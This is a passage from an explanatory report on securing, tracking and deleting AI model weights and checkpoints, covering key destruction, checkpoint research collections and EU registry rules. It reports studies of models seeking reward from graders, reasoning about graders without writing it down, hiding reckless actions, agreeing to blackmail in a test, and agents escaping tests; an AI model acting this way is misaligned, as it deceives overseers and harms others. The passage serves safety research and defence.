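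Cached keys pose a milder version of the backup problem. Some software keeps the usable data key in memory so that it doesn't have to contact the service for every file. The cache normally disappears when the program stops, but an intruder who copied the data key before then can still decrypt the files after the wrapping key is destroyed.

Several checkpoints can also end up depending on the same encryption key without anyone choosing it. If a system stores only the changes since a base checkpoint, destroying the base's key makes the later files useless too, so the company has to write a new base before destroying the key.

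Decrypted copies are probably the most common reason that destroying a key fails to delete a model. Every export, evaluation and fine-tuning job starts by decrypting the weights, and whatever it saves is encrypted with a different key or not at all. In the earlier example with 40 copies, destroying the key to the two full checkpoints would leave 38 working copies of the model.

### What a proof of deletion can cover

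Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the erasure technique finished without errors, mostly by looking at the status the tool reports. Validation means deciding that the result is good enough given how sensitive the data is. They consider it unnecessary to read back samples of the erased storage unless the organization requires it. They recommend a certificate for each device, with details such as the serial number, the erasure method, and the name of the person who checked it.

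An organization can have a certificate for every device it erased and still miss a copy, because it may have lost track of other devices before they reached the place where it erases them. For checkpoints, the equivalent evidence would be a log entry for the removal of each known version and a signed statement from the key service that it had destroyed the key. Both cover only what the company already knew about, and no test can rule out a copy on a drive that isn't in the records.

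Cryptographers have looked for proofs of deletion that don't depend on trusting the machine's owner. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed a "proof of secure erasure" for small devices. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for a checksum of all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns the correct checksum must have overwritten whatever it held before. Later designs reduced the amount of data the verifier has to send.

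The same test could in principle work on a server. Filling 30 TB of disks over a 100-gigabit connection would take 40 minutes. But the proof assumes that the verifier knows exactly how much memory the machine has and that the machine can't get help from another one during the test. Spare flash cells can make the memory count wrong, at least if someone has tampered with the drive's software, and an ordinary data center network lets machines help each other. Even a perfect result would apply only to that machine at that moment, because the owner could have copied the weights elsewhere before the test.

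In 2020, Broadbent and Islam described a quantum encryption method in which the recipient of a message can prove that they deleted it, so that even someone who later obtains the key can't read it. The method works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. It isn't practical for terabytes of weights, because the encrypted message has to exist in quantum form. It also works only if the recipient didn't have the key before deleting the message, and a company that has been running a model already had the key.

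These methods are most useful when one organization has to convince another that it has deleted its copies, for instance when a cloud partner returns a rented server or a government finishes using a model. A developer checking its own storage gains more from making fewer copies, because it then has fewer to find.

### Reasons to keep weights

Some copies are worth keeping, but the reasons for keeping them usually cover fewer files than a team might assume.

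| Reason | Weights needed | Optimizer state needed? | Must they be online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a crash or corrupted training | A few recent checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Returning to an earlier released version | The previous finished model | No | Yes, for a while |
| Audits of past tests | The exact version tested | No | No |
| Investigating an incident | The version that was running, perhaps some intermediate checkpoints | Only to repeat part of the training | No |
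| Legal hold | Whatever the legal duty covers | Possibly | No |
| Promise to preserve a model | The finished model | No | No |

A legal hold is a duty to keep material that may be evidence in a lawsuit or investigation. It can cover intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state, and it overrides the normal deletion schedule. The company should be able to suspend deletion for the affected files without suspending it for every other run. Researchers also have reasons to study intermediate checkpoints, but they don't need every one that a crash-recovery system writes.

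Promises to preserve a model are newer. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep "the weights of all publicly released models," and those of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the interests of users and researchers, and tests in which some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. Its most speculative reason was that the models might have interests that matter morally.

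*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, has since added an exception to the promise for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also adds an intention to find a way of preserving them if Anthropic ceases to exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had criticized the original promise for ending with the company and suggested that someone else should be ready to take over. Such a handover would give another organization a full set of weights to protect.

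Keeping a model available to users takes much more than storing its weights. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying users. Anthropic hasn't promised this for other models, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Serving a model also keeps its decrypted weights in the memory of running servers. Storage alone is cheap, since the 16-bit weights of a hundred models with 405 billion weights each would take up 81 TB, which fits on three large hard drives.

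The strongest objection to preserving weights is that a model may turn out to be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines that a company discovers, some time after release, that its model is extremely good at something like building biological weapons. Someone might steal the preserved weights, or an AI system might smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that the company should then delete them, and that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to preserve weights when it might have to break that promise. He also rejects keeping weights to avoid provoking a model, because he thinks nobody should deploy a model that needs such treatment.

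Anthropic's later exception for extreme cases could allow deleting such a model, although its only example is a legal requirement. The objection is strongest for a model whose weights have never left the company, and weaker for one that is already widely available to download, since destroying the developer's copy would change little.

Anthropic's commitment sets a minimum time for keeping finished models, but no maximum for them or for intermediate checkpoints. The model protections listed on its transparency page, updated in July 2026, include two-party controls and multifactor authentication, which limit who can use a copy but not how long it exists. Lablup's storage figures for Solar Open are better evidence of actual practice, and they suggest that the model's developers kept most of their checkpoints.

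### Moving the archive offline

Most reasons for keeping weights allow for a delay of a day or more in retrieving them. A company can therefore put those copies on encrypted drives, disconnect the drives so that someone who breaks into the network can't reach them, and store them in two locked places in case of fire. A thief would have to take a drive and also get the key, which the company can split among three people so that any two of them must cooperate to use it.

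A reader of Haggstrom's post made a similar proposal for dangerous models, in which safety researchers could study the weights in an isolated facility until a fixed deletion date. This would give investigators time to find out what went wrong, but deleting the weights on a fixed date would conflict with a promise to preserve the model for the company's lifetime. The model can't help with its own escape while its weights are encrypted on a disconnected drive, because it can't run, but that danger returns whenever researchers decrypt and run it.

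Offline drives wear out, so staff need to read them from time to time and compare checksums, which they can do on the encrypted files without using the key. Losing the key would make every copy of the archive unreadable, so the company needs backups of it. However, the company should avoid backing up the key for any checkpoint it plans to erase.

The two aims are compatible if the company uses separate keys for them. It can carefully back up a small number of archive keys and give each temporary checkpoint a key that exists only in the key service. If a temporary checkpoint turns out to matter, for example because of a lawsuit, staff can decrypt it and re-encrypt it under an archive key. They should do this on a machine inside the protected zone and wipe its disk afterward, because the process briefly creates a decrypted copy.

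## Public checkpoint collections: what researchers gain from keeping intermediate models

Deleting old checkpoints destroys the record of how a model developed. Researchers have to test versions from before and after a change to find out when a model learned a skill or started to cheat. A few open projects publish hundreds of intermediate checkpoints for this purpose. Leading AI companies keep theirs private, and the checkpoints most useful to safety researchers can also be the most attractive to a thief.

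### Three open collections

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and 154 checkpoints of each. The models come in eight sizes, each trained once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. Within each set, the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and anyone can reconstruct which text a model had seen by a given checkpoint. At 16 bits per weight, all 2,464 checkpoints would take up about 15 TB, less than three full checkpoints of the 405-billion-weight model.

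*LLM360 K2* reports that the developers of K2, an open model with 65 billion weights, saved 360 checkpoints in the first stage of training but had uploaded only 120 because they lacked storage. Another 20 from the second stage bring the public total to 140. Each is more than 100 GB, which is consistent with a file that contains the 16-bit weights (130 GB) but not the optimizer state. The team also published checkpoints from two failures in which the model's prediction error suddenly jumped. Each time, the developers let the faulty run continue for a few steps so that others could study it, then went back to an earlier checkpoint.

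The newest collection is from Ai2, a nonprofit institute that develops the Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes releasing the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) presents five smaller models that Ai2 designed as a modern successor to Pythia.

| Collection | Models | Public checkpoints | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 16, with up to 12 billion weights | 154 per model | Step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
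| K2 | 1, with 65 billion weights | 140 | Even within each stage |
| Olmicro | 5, with up to 2.7 billion weights | 1,707 in total | Every 1,000 steps, or every 5,000 in the last stage for the four smaller models |

### Why early training needs more saves

A model changes much faster at the start of training than later. Its prediction error, apart from a part that no amount of training removes, falls roughly as a power of the number of steps *t*:

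$$L(t)\approx A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

Doubling the training step *t* multiplies this error by 2 to the power −*α*, whatever *t* is. If *α* were 0.1, the error would fall by 7 percent between steps 500 and 1,000, and by another 7 percent between steps 50,000 and 100,000. Checkpoints saved at powers of two therefore capture changes of similar size, while most evenly spaced checkpoints come from a period when the average error hardly changes.

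Pythia's training run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints. Without the ten early ones, researchers would have had nothing between the random starting weights and step 1,000, by which point the model had trained on two billion tokens. The second half of the run accounts for 72 of the checkpoints.

However, the average error can hide sudden changes in particular abilities, some of which come late in training. This is a good reason to combine both kinds of spacing, as Pythia does.

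### Late changes in what a model knows

Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, 45 percent of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights became more accurate on questions whose terms were common in the training text. Earlier checkpoints didn't show this pattern, and smaller models mostly never did. With only the finished models, researchers could have found the pattern but not how late in training it appeared.

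They also used the known order of the training text to study memorization. If models remembered recent text better, a developer could put sensitive passages early in the run and hope the model forgot them. But a passage's position made no difference to the chance that the model memorized it. Memorized passages turned up in the training sequence much like random events at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). If a stretch of text contains λ of them on average, the chance that it contains exactly *k* is

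$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

If memorized passages are spread at random through the training data, with an average of one per stretch, 37 percent of stretches would contain none. Moving a passage to another point in the data won't keep the model from memorizing it, so a developer who wants to prevent that has to remove the passage.

Researchers can also use a checkpoint to rerun part of training with one thing changed. In another Pythia experiment, they retrained models on the last 7 or 21 percent of the text with mostly feminine pronouns, which lowered the models' scores on tests of gender bias. Because they started from checkpoints, they did not have to repeat the first 93 or 79 percent of training.

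Some questions need only a few checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten from a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. The first came after one billion tokens of training and the last after about four trillion, with each checkpoint trained on roughly 2.5 times as much text as the one before. As the model mastered the formal rules of language, its internal activity came to predict activity in one half of the brain better than in the other.

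### How unwanted behavior develops

The clearest safety result so far concerns reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes the grader rewards, even if its developers want something else. The grader is the program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint paper by OpenAI and the outside safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a run that trained abilities and included no safety training.

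A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

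| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one if it believes the grader rewards honesty. Someone who tested only the late checkpoint with this method would have found the problem, but couldn't have known that it grew during the run. The researchers found a similar upward trend, on average, in 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When they tested a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, without the grader, the model's preference changed little. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular,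 rather than to instructions in general.

The promise test compared only two checkpoints, and the trend was stronger in some coding tests than in others. The results also don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because these checkpoints had no safety training.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the o3 experiment on public Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently. An outsider could run this test because Ai2 had published both checkpoints, while repeating the original experiment requires OpenAI's permission.

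In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a version of Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no later stage of training. SFT teaches a model to imitate example answers, which another model (the teacher) often writes. This version of Gemini had three traits that other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test.

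They compared its training with Olmo's and traced these two traits largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but leaving those prompts out did not. So a developer who only deletes the examples that look bad may not remove the behavior. Testing the checkpoint saved right after this stage avoids confusing the stage's effects with those of later training.

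### Snapshots in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, and some now include results from earlier snapshots. Højmark and colleagues collect several from Anthropic's cards:

- Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check, then adapted their answers to it.
- A monitor that reads Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.
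- Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders without writing it down, and did so more as training continued. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

The Fable 5 result most clearly shows what developers would miss by testing only the finished model. A developer who read only the model's written reasoning could see as much of it at the end of training as at the start, even though hidden reasoning had increased. Measuring the finished model's internal activity could detect the hidden reasoning, but couldn't show when it began or which part of training to change.

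Earlier versions of a model can also do things that the final one doesn't. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's account of reckless actions during tests and early internal use. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done. If Anthropic had examined only the final version, it might have had no reason to look for this.

Researchers are also trying to explain why traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to find and remove the pressure that produces a bad trait, instead of correcting the model afterward.

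### What each side can fairly claim

The best argument for keeping many checkpoints is that nobody knows in advance which questions will matter. OpenAI had delivered o3 to Los Alamos by May 2025, 14 months before Højmark and colleagues published their method of looking for reward-seeking. If the company had kept only the finished model and a list of test scores, nobody could have later applied that method to earlier checkpoints.

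Researchers also have good reasons to ask for the weights themselves. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that auditors who can only send questions to a model do shallow work. Such tests are unreliable at finding inputs that make the model misbehave, and its internal workings are almost impossible to study without computing gradients. The o3 experiment needed even more access, because the researchers had to fine-tune two copies for every comparison. They trained small adapters, so the fine-tuning didn't have to produce complete new models.

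The security team can answer that these files are especially risky to share, because losing a late checkpoint from a run without safety training could be as bad as losing a helpful-only model. If an audit is too shallow, the company can arrange a better one, but it can't undo a leak. Each research team that keeps its own copy adds another place from which the weights can leak.

Open projects avoid most of this conflict because their models are weaker than others that anyone can download. The K2 team argued that releasing its final model added no risk, since the freely available Llama 3 performed better. A company with the world's strongest model can't make that argument, so it should ask how much of the research it can support without giving outsiders a copy.

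### How many checkpoints a study uses

Researchers ask for dense collections but often use only a small part of them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills emerge, needed models with relatively dense checkpoints but sampled only about 20 from each of nine models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which examines how models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, used all 154 checkpoints for a Pythia model with 14 million weights but only 20 for the larger sizes.

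*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 27 checkpoints for Pythia and 42 for Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 selection is a good template for a company's own checkpoint schedule. Each of the three training stages starts with checkpoints at doubling intervals, because new data can make a model change quickly again, and ends with several close together.

A company could therefore keep far fewer files, but which ones it keeps matters. Take a run of 100,000 steps with the 405-billion-weight model, leaving out the random starting weights and always keeping the final step:

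| Schedule | Files | Files from the first 1,000 steps | Longest gap | Full checkpoints | 16-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 100 | 1 | 1,000 steps | 567 TB | 81 TB |
| Powers of two | 18 | 10 | 34,464 steps | 102 TB | 15 TB |
| Powers of two to 8,192, then every 10,000 steps | 24 | 10 | 10,000 steps | 136 TB | 19 TB |

The last power of two is 65,536, so a powers-of-two schedule saves nothing in the final third of the run except the final checkpoint. If the model began to cheat at step 80,000, researchers could locate the change to within 1,000 steps using regular saves, but only to somewhere in the last 34,464 steps using powers of two. Powers of two work better for a change at step 300, which they would place between steps 256 and 512. The loss of detail late in training matters in practice, because with powers of two alone, researchers would have known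 only that Pythia's late change happened between steps 65,536 and 131,072.

The mixed schedule requires six more files and is probably the best of the three. If the team also keeps the optimizer state and the order of the data, it can recreate a missing checkpoint by rerunning training from the one before it. With the mixed schedule, this never takes more than a tenth of the original computing, though the copy may not match exactly because of rounding differences between GPUs.

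Thinning the collection saves a lot of storage but does less for security, because all three schedules keep the finished model, and deleting other files protected by the same control doesn't make a break-in less likely. Thinning helps more when each research team downloads its own set, but only if some teams no longer need a copy.

### Keeping something other than the full checkpoint

Leaving the optimizer state out of a checkpoint mainly reduces storage costs. It offers little protection against theft, because a thief can run the model without it. Researchers can still test the model, examine its internal activity and fine-tune it, but they can't smoothly resume the original training run, as experiments like the pronoun one require.

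Saving a checkpoint's answers and test results instead of its weights protects the model much better. The K2 team publishes a gallery of its checkpoints' answers to the same prompts, along with the raw results of standard tests. Storing 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens from each of 100 checkpoints would take about 400 MB. A reader could see when the model's answers changed without having access to any weights.

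Recordings of internal activity are much larger. For the largest Llama 3 model, storing the output of every layer takes about 4 MB per token, so recordings for 200,000 tokens take about as much space as the 16-bit weights. Researchers also can't use saved measurements to answer questions that nobody thought to ask during training. The company can reduce this problem by keeping a few checkpoints for later experiments and only the measurements from the rest.

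Small open models can stand in for a secret one in some research. Ai2 suggests using Olmicro to trace how abilities emerge, and to test different training methods by branching from a checkpoint. A trend line fitted to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. Larger open models are useful too. According to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire used Ai2's open training tools to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples, then tested fixes.

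But an average score is easier to predict than a particular behavior. Someone studying only Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights would have largely missed the late change in how Pythia models answered questions, and studying only Olmo 3 would not have revealed the reward-seeking in o3. Stand-in models are useful for developing a method and finding its mistakes, but a company still has to apply the method to its own checkpoints before it can conclude anything about its model.

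### Bringing researchers to the weights

Volkov and colleagues propose that auditors work with the weights in secure reading rooms like those governments use for classified documents. Visitors leave their phones at the door, guards control the entrance, and nobody carries drives in or out. In a milder version, auditors use locked-down laptops without working ports, which only display what runs on the company's machines.

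Either arrangement makes copying slow. If a screen shows 5,000 characters at a time, 0.2 TB of compressed weights would fill 40 million screens, which would take about 15 months to copy at one screen per second. Malicious software could put far more data on each screen for a camera to record, so the ban on phones matters as much as the missing ports. The laptops give less protection against this because auditors can use them in rooms that nobody has searched.

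Volkov and colleagues suggest placing reading rooms in universities and cities with many AI researchers. A room with its own GPUs and a copy of the weights is one more place to protect. If the room only has screens connected to the company's machines, it adds no copies, but the connection needs its own limit on outgoing data.

Volkov and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether working in such a room would reduce researchers' productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. The o3 study shows that outside researchers can at least contribute to work on unreleased checkpoints. Apollo Research has also announced a pilot "towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI." But such partnerships give the company a say in who studies its models, so an auditor who depends on them may find it harder to publish unfavorable findings.

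On-site access also fits RAND's SL3 guidelines, which let more people run code on the weights than copy them. A company can save its limited on-site places for researchers who need late checkpoints. It could share files from the first few hundred steps more freely if it first removes the configuration files and any training text, since a model at that stage can do almost nothing. The names and sizes of the matrices would still reveal the architecture, so a company that wants to keep its design secret shouldn't publish even these files.

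## The EU Code of Practice registry and the tracking of weight copies

A company can protect or delete only the copies of its weights that it knows about. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues therefore ask developers of the most advanced models to keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security rules don't mention checkpoints, though they probably cover the valuable ones. A list of locations is also too coarse to track individual checkpoints, because one storage bucket can hold thousands.

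### What the security rules require

The Code refers to weights as "model parameters." They count as unreleased until anyone can download them, so the rules also cover a model that customers can use only over the internet. An appendix sets six objectives and lists a method for each:

| Objective | Listed method | Effect on checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Account for all stored copies | A secure internal registry of devices and locations | The registry should include buckets, shared file systems, local disks and offline drives |
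| Prevent unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with alerts if someone copies weights to such a device | Researchers can't move a checkpoint to their own laptops without approval |
| Protect weights in transport and at rest | Encryption with at least 256-bit security and keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in a computer | Machines encrypt the shards before storing or sending them |
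| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep data without power | A decrypted copy can be in host memory but not on a local disk |
| Protect weights in use | Hardware for encrypted computing, where appropriate | The live copy in GPU memory gets some protection from administrators |
| Prevent unauthorized physical access | Restricted entry and regular inspections | Buildings with backup copies need the same care as the training site |

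The first method is weaker than its objective, which covers every copy, because the registry lists only devices and locations. In the earlier example with 40 copies in 23 places, a company could list all 23 places without knowing how many copies each one held.

Alerts about unmanaged devices may also come too late, because a 4-bit copy of the 405-billion-weight model takes less than three minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second internal connection. The access controls therefore have to block the transfer, with the alert as a backup.

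Companies have considerable freedom in how they meet these objectives. Each company decides which attackers to defend against, but must include insiders and outside criminal groups. Samwald and colleagues define the outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to the attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. A company can replace any listed method with another that achieves the same objective if it explains the choice to the EU's AI Office. A company that keeps its keys in a central key service instead of on TPMs would probably need to provide such an explanation. Companies can also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

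The duty to protect a model's weights ends once the company has published or "securely deleted" them. The glossary doesn't define secure deletion, so the US guidance on erasing data may be the best available standard.

### Whether intermediate checkpoints count

The Code's rules apply throughout a model's life, including development before release. The glossary generally defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safety measures. A late checkpoint from before refusal training fits this definition well. However, the glossary's examples are versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures, and don't include different points in one training run, so a company could argue that a checkpoint isn't a separate version. That argument looks weak for a late checkpoint, because signatories have agreed to interpret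 the rules according to their purpose.

The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, and the glossary says to make this comparison for a single version at a time. The first checkpoints of a run are therefore probably exempt, and later ones would come under the rules once they caught up with the best open models. An old checkpoint could also become exempt when a better open model appears. A company would have to test its checkpoints continually to know which were exempt, so it is simpler to register all of them from the start.

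The AI Office may not learn how a company protects its checkpoints until long after the company creates them. The detailed report on a model's security is due when the company puts the model on the market. Before that, the office gets only a high-level description of the company's general approach. If a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, it may never have to submit the detailed report.

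A company that discovers a theft of weights has five days to send the AI Office an initial report. The glossary's definition of such a theft covers unauthorized access as well as copying, but only "from their secure storage." Read literally, this excludes theft from a forgotten, poorly protected storage bucket. The AI Office would probably reject that reading, but a company is unlikely to notice a theft from a bucket it has forgotten, and the five days don't start until it does.

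### Who has to comply, and what happens if they don't

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act and demonstrate compliance in another way.

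The security rules are relevant to only some of the signatories. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face these obligations.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, although SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the start for models that already existed. The office can demand documents, test models and require corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office monitors signatories mainly for whether they follow the Code, so a signatory without a registry would have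 to show how else it accounts for its copies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that cybersecurity was among the subjects.

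The first formal cases under the AI Act may have little to do with stored weights. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January over AI agents that escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

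Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the companies' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance. Under the security rules, for example, a company chooses which attackers to guard against and can propose its own alternatives to the listed methods.

### RAND's inventory of production models

RAND's 2024 report went further than a registry, advising companies at SL2 and above to centralize all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access. A company that kept copies in 23 locations could satisfy the EU rule by listing the locations, but to follow RAND's advice it would have to remove the weights from most of them.

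A later list of security controls from RAND includes "a centralized inventory for production ML models." A production model is normally one in regular use. On that reading, the inventory leaves out intermediate checkpoints, abandoned runs and most research copies, the ones a company is most likely to forget.

Other controls on the list seem to cover checkpoints. They include encryption while systems generate and store weights, and secure settings on those systems. A company could therefore encrypt every checkpoint and follow the whole list without knowing how many checkpoints it had. RAND also recommends regular backups and says they help prevent theft. Backups protect against loss, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

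### A record for every checkpoint

A 54-day training run that saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes writes about 4,000 of them. If each consisted of 27,000 files, as on ByteDance's cluster, the company training the model would have to track 108 million files. Training software that kept only the latest three checkpoints would delete each one after about an hour, so a daily scan of the storage system would find only 3 of the 76 written that day. The company therefore can't rely on scans and needs to create a record every time it saves a checkpoint.

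One record per checkpoint is enough if it comes with a manifest, a list of all the files with their sizes and hashes. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash, and two different files will practically never have the same one. Each machine can hash its own files as it saves them. Hashing one GPU's 630 MB share at 1 GB per second takes about 0.6 seconds. The 27,000 hashes take up less than 1 MB, and a hash of the manifest identifies the checkpoint.

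The software should create the record before it writes the first file. If a machine crashes during the upload, the record stays marked incomplete, and the company knows that the bucket may contain nearly all of a checkpoint. To enforce this, the key service can issue encryption keys only for checkpoints that have a record.

For the checkpoint from step 40,250 in the earlier example, the record might look like this:

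| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Run A, step 40,250 |
| Status | Complete since March 1, 14:10 |
| Contents | Full training state, 5.67 TB |
| Manifest | 26,880 files; manifest hash begins 7c1e |
| Parent | Run A, step 40,000 |
| Locations | Main bucket, shared file system |
| Encryption key | Number 40250, used for no other checkpoint |
| Owner | Head of the training team |
| Expiry date | March 8 |
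| Reason for keeping | Investigation of possible data corruption |

An exported or fine-tuned model gets its own record, with a parent link to the checkpoint it came from. A model that combines layers from two checkpoints has two parents. If someone later finds that a checkpoint contains damaged weights, staff can follow the links to every model made from it. Before destroying a key, they can also use the links to find exports that would remain readable.

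The owner decides whether a checkpoint is still needed, so the company has to name a new owner when the current one leaves. A checkpoint for crash recovery might expire after an hour by default, and anyone who wants to keep it longer would have to give a reason. The company should keep the record after deleting the files, because it needs evidence of the deletion and a way to identify the checkpoint if a copy turns up later.

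### Comparing the records with what is in storage

Some copies will still go unregistered, because people copy files by hand and older tools don't create records. The company can find many of them by regularly listing everything in storage and comparing the list with the inventory.

| What the scan finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Files without a record | Someone copied them by hand or used an unregistered tool | Find out where they came from, then register or delete them |
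| A record without files | Someone deleted them outside the normal process | Check the logs for sabotage or theft |
| Files with the wrong hash | Damage or tampering | Keep every job from loading them |
| Files past their expiry date | The clean-up failed, or a write-once lock is still active | Delete them, or record when the lock ends |

Suppose a scan on March 20 finds a folder called "eval-tmp" in a second region, with 0.81 TB of files that match no hash in the inventory. Their total size matches the model's 16-bit weights, which suggests they are a copy. The access logs show that on March 3, an evaluation job read the checkpoint from step 40,250 and wrote this folder within the hour. The job had exported the weights and did not delete the copy afterward.

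The company deleted the original checkpoint, step 40,250, on schedule on March 8. The inventory then listed no remaining copies, but the evaluation job's export was still in the folder, and anyone who could open the folder could have taken a working model. Staff now have to delete the export or register it with step 40,250 as its parent. They should also check who else opened the folder in those 17 days and change the evaluation job so that it registers its exports.

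A scan for weight copies has to include soft-deleted files, older versions and unfinished uploads, which an ordinary file list omits. It should also cover every storage account the company pays for. The cloud provider's bill is a useful check because the provider charges for data whether or not anyone has registered it. Neither the scan nor the bill will reveal a copy on an employee's private drive or in a partner's data center.

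### Why a hash can't find a converted copy

Changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash, so hashes reveal tampering reliably but can't find copies in another form. If someone rounds the weights to 4 bits, compresses them or encrypts them, the hashes of the new files won't match the old ones.

Hashes can fail to identify a copy even when every weight stays the same. Suppose one file contains weights 1 and 2 and another contains weights 3 and 4. If someone re-splits them so that one file has weights 1 and 3 and the other has 2 and 4, neither new file will match an old hash. The company can solve this by also hashing each complete matrix in a standard order, regardless of how the files divide it, but those hashes still won't match if the weights have been rounded.

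To find rounded copies, the company needs a test that tolerates small differences. It could record the values of 10,000 weights at secret positions, then compare them with the values at the same positions in a suspicious file. For two unrelated models, the correlation between the two sets of values would typically differ from zero by only about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=0.01$$

The correlation between the recorded sample and the same weights in a copy rounded to 4 bits would be about 0.99 if the weights roughly follow a bell curve. Checkpoints saved close together would also match one another, so the test can identify the training run more easily than the exact step. The recorded sample is far too small to be useful to a thief.

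This test can't read an encrypted file, and it fails if someone has rearranged the weights without changing the model's answers. In those cases, the company may have to rely on access logs and the presence of large, unexplained files.

### Signed checkpoints

A hash stored next to a checkpoint doesn't prove that the files are genuine, because an intruder who replaces a file can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. A signing service signs the manifest with a secret key, and any machine with the matching public key can check that the service approved exactly these files. RAND's later list recommends signatures as well as hashes for this reason.

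Signing can also help the company keep its inventory complete. If its machines load only signed weights, a team that converts a checkpoint has to get the result signed before using it, and the signing service can create the inventory record when it signs. The forgotten export in the example wouldn't have run on the company's servers without a record. To avoid slowing research too much, the service could automatically sign the output of approved conversion tools.

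A thief can simply ignore the signature, since software on other machines will load the weights without it.

### Watermarks that differ from copy to copy

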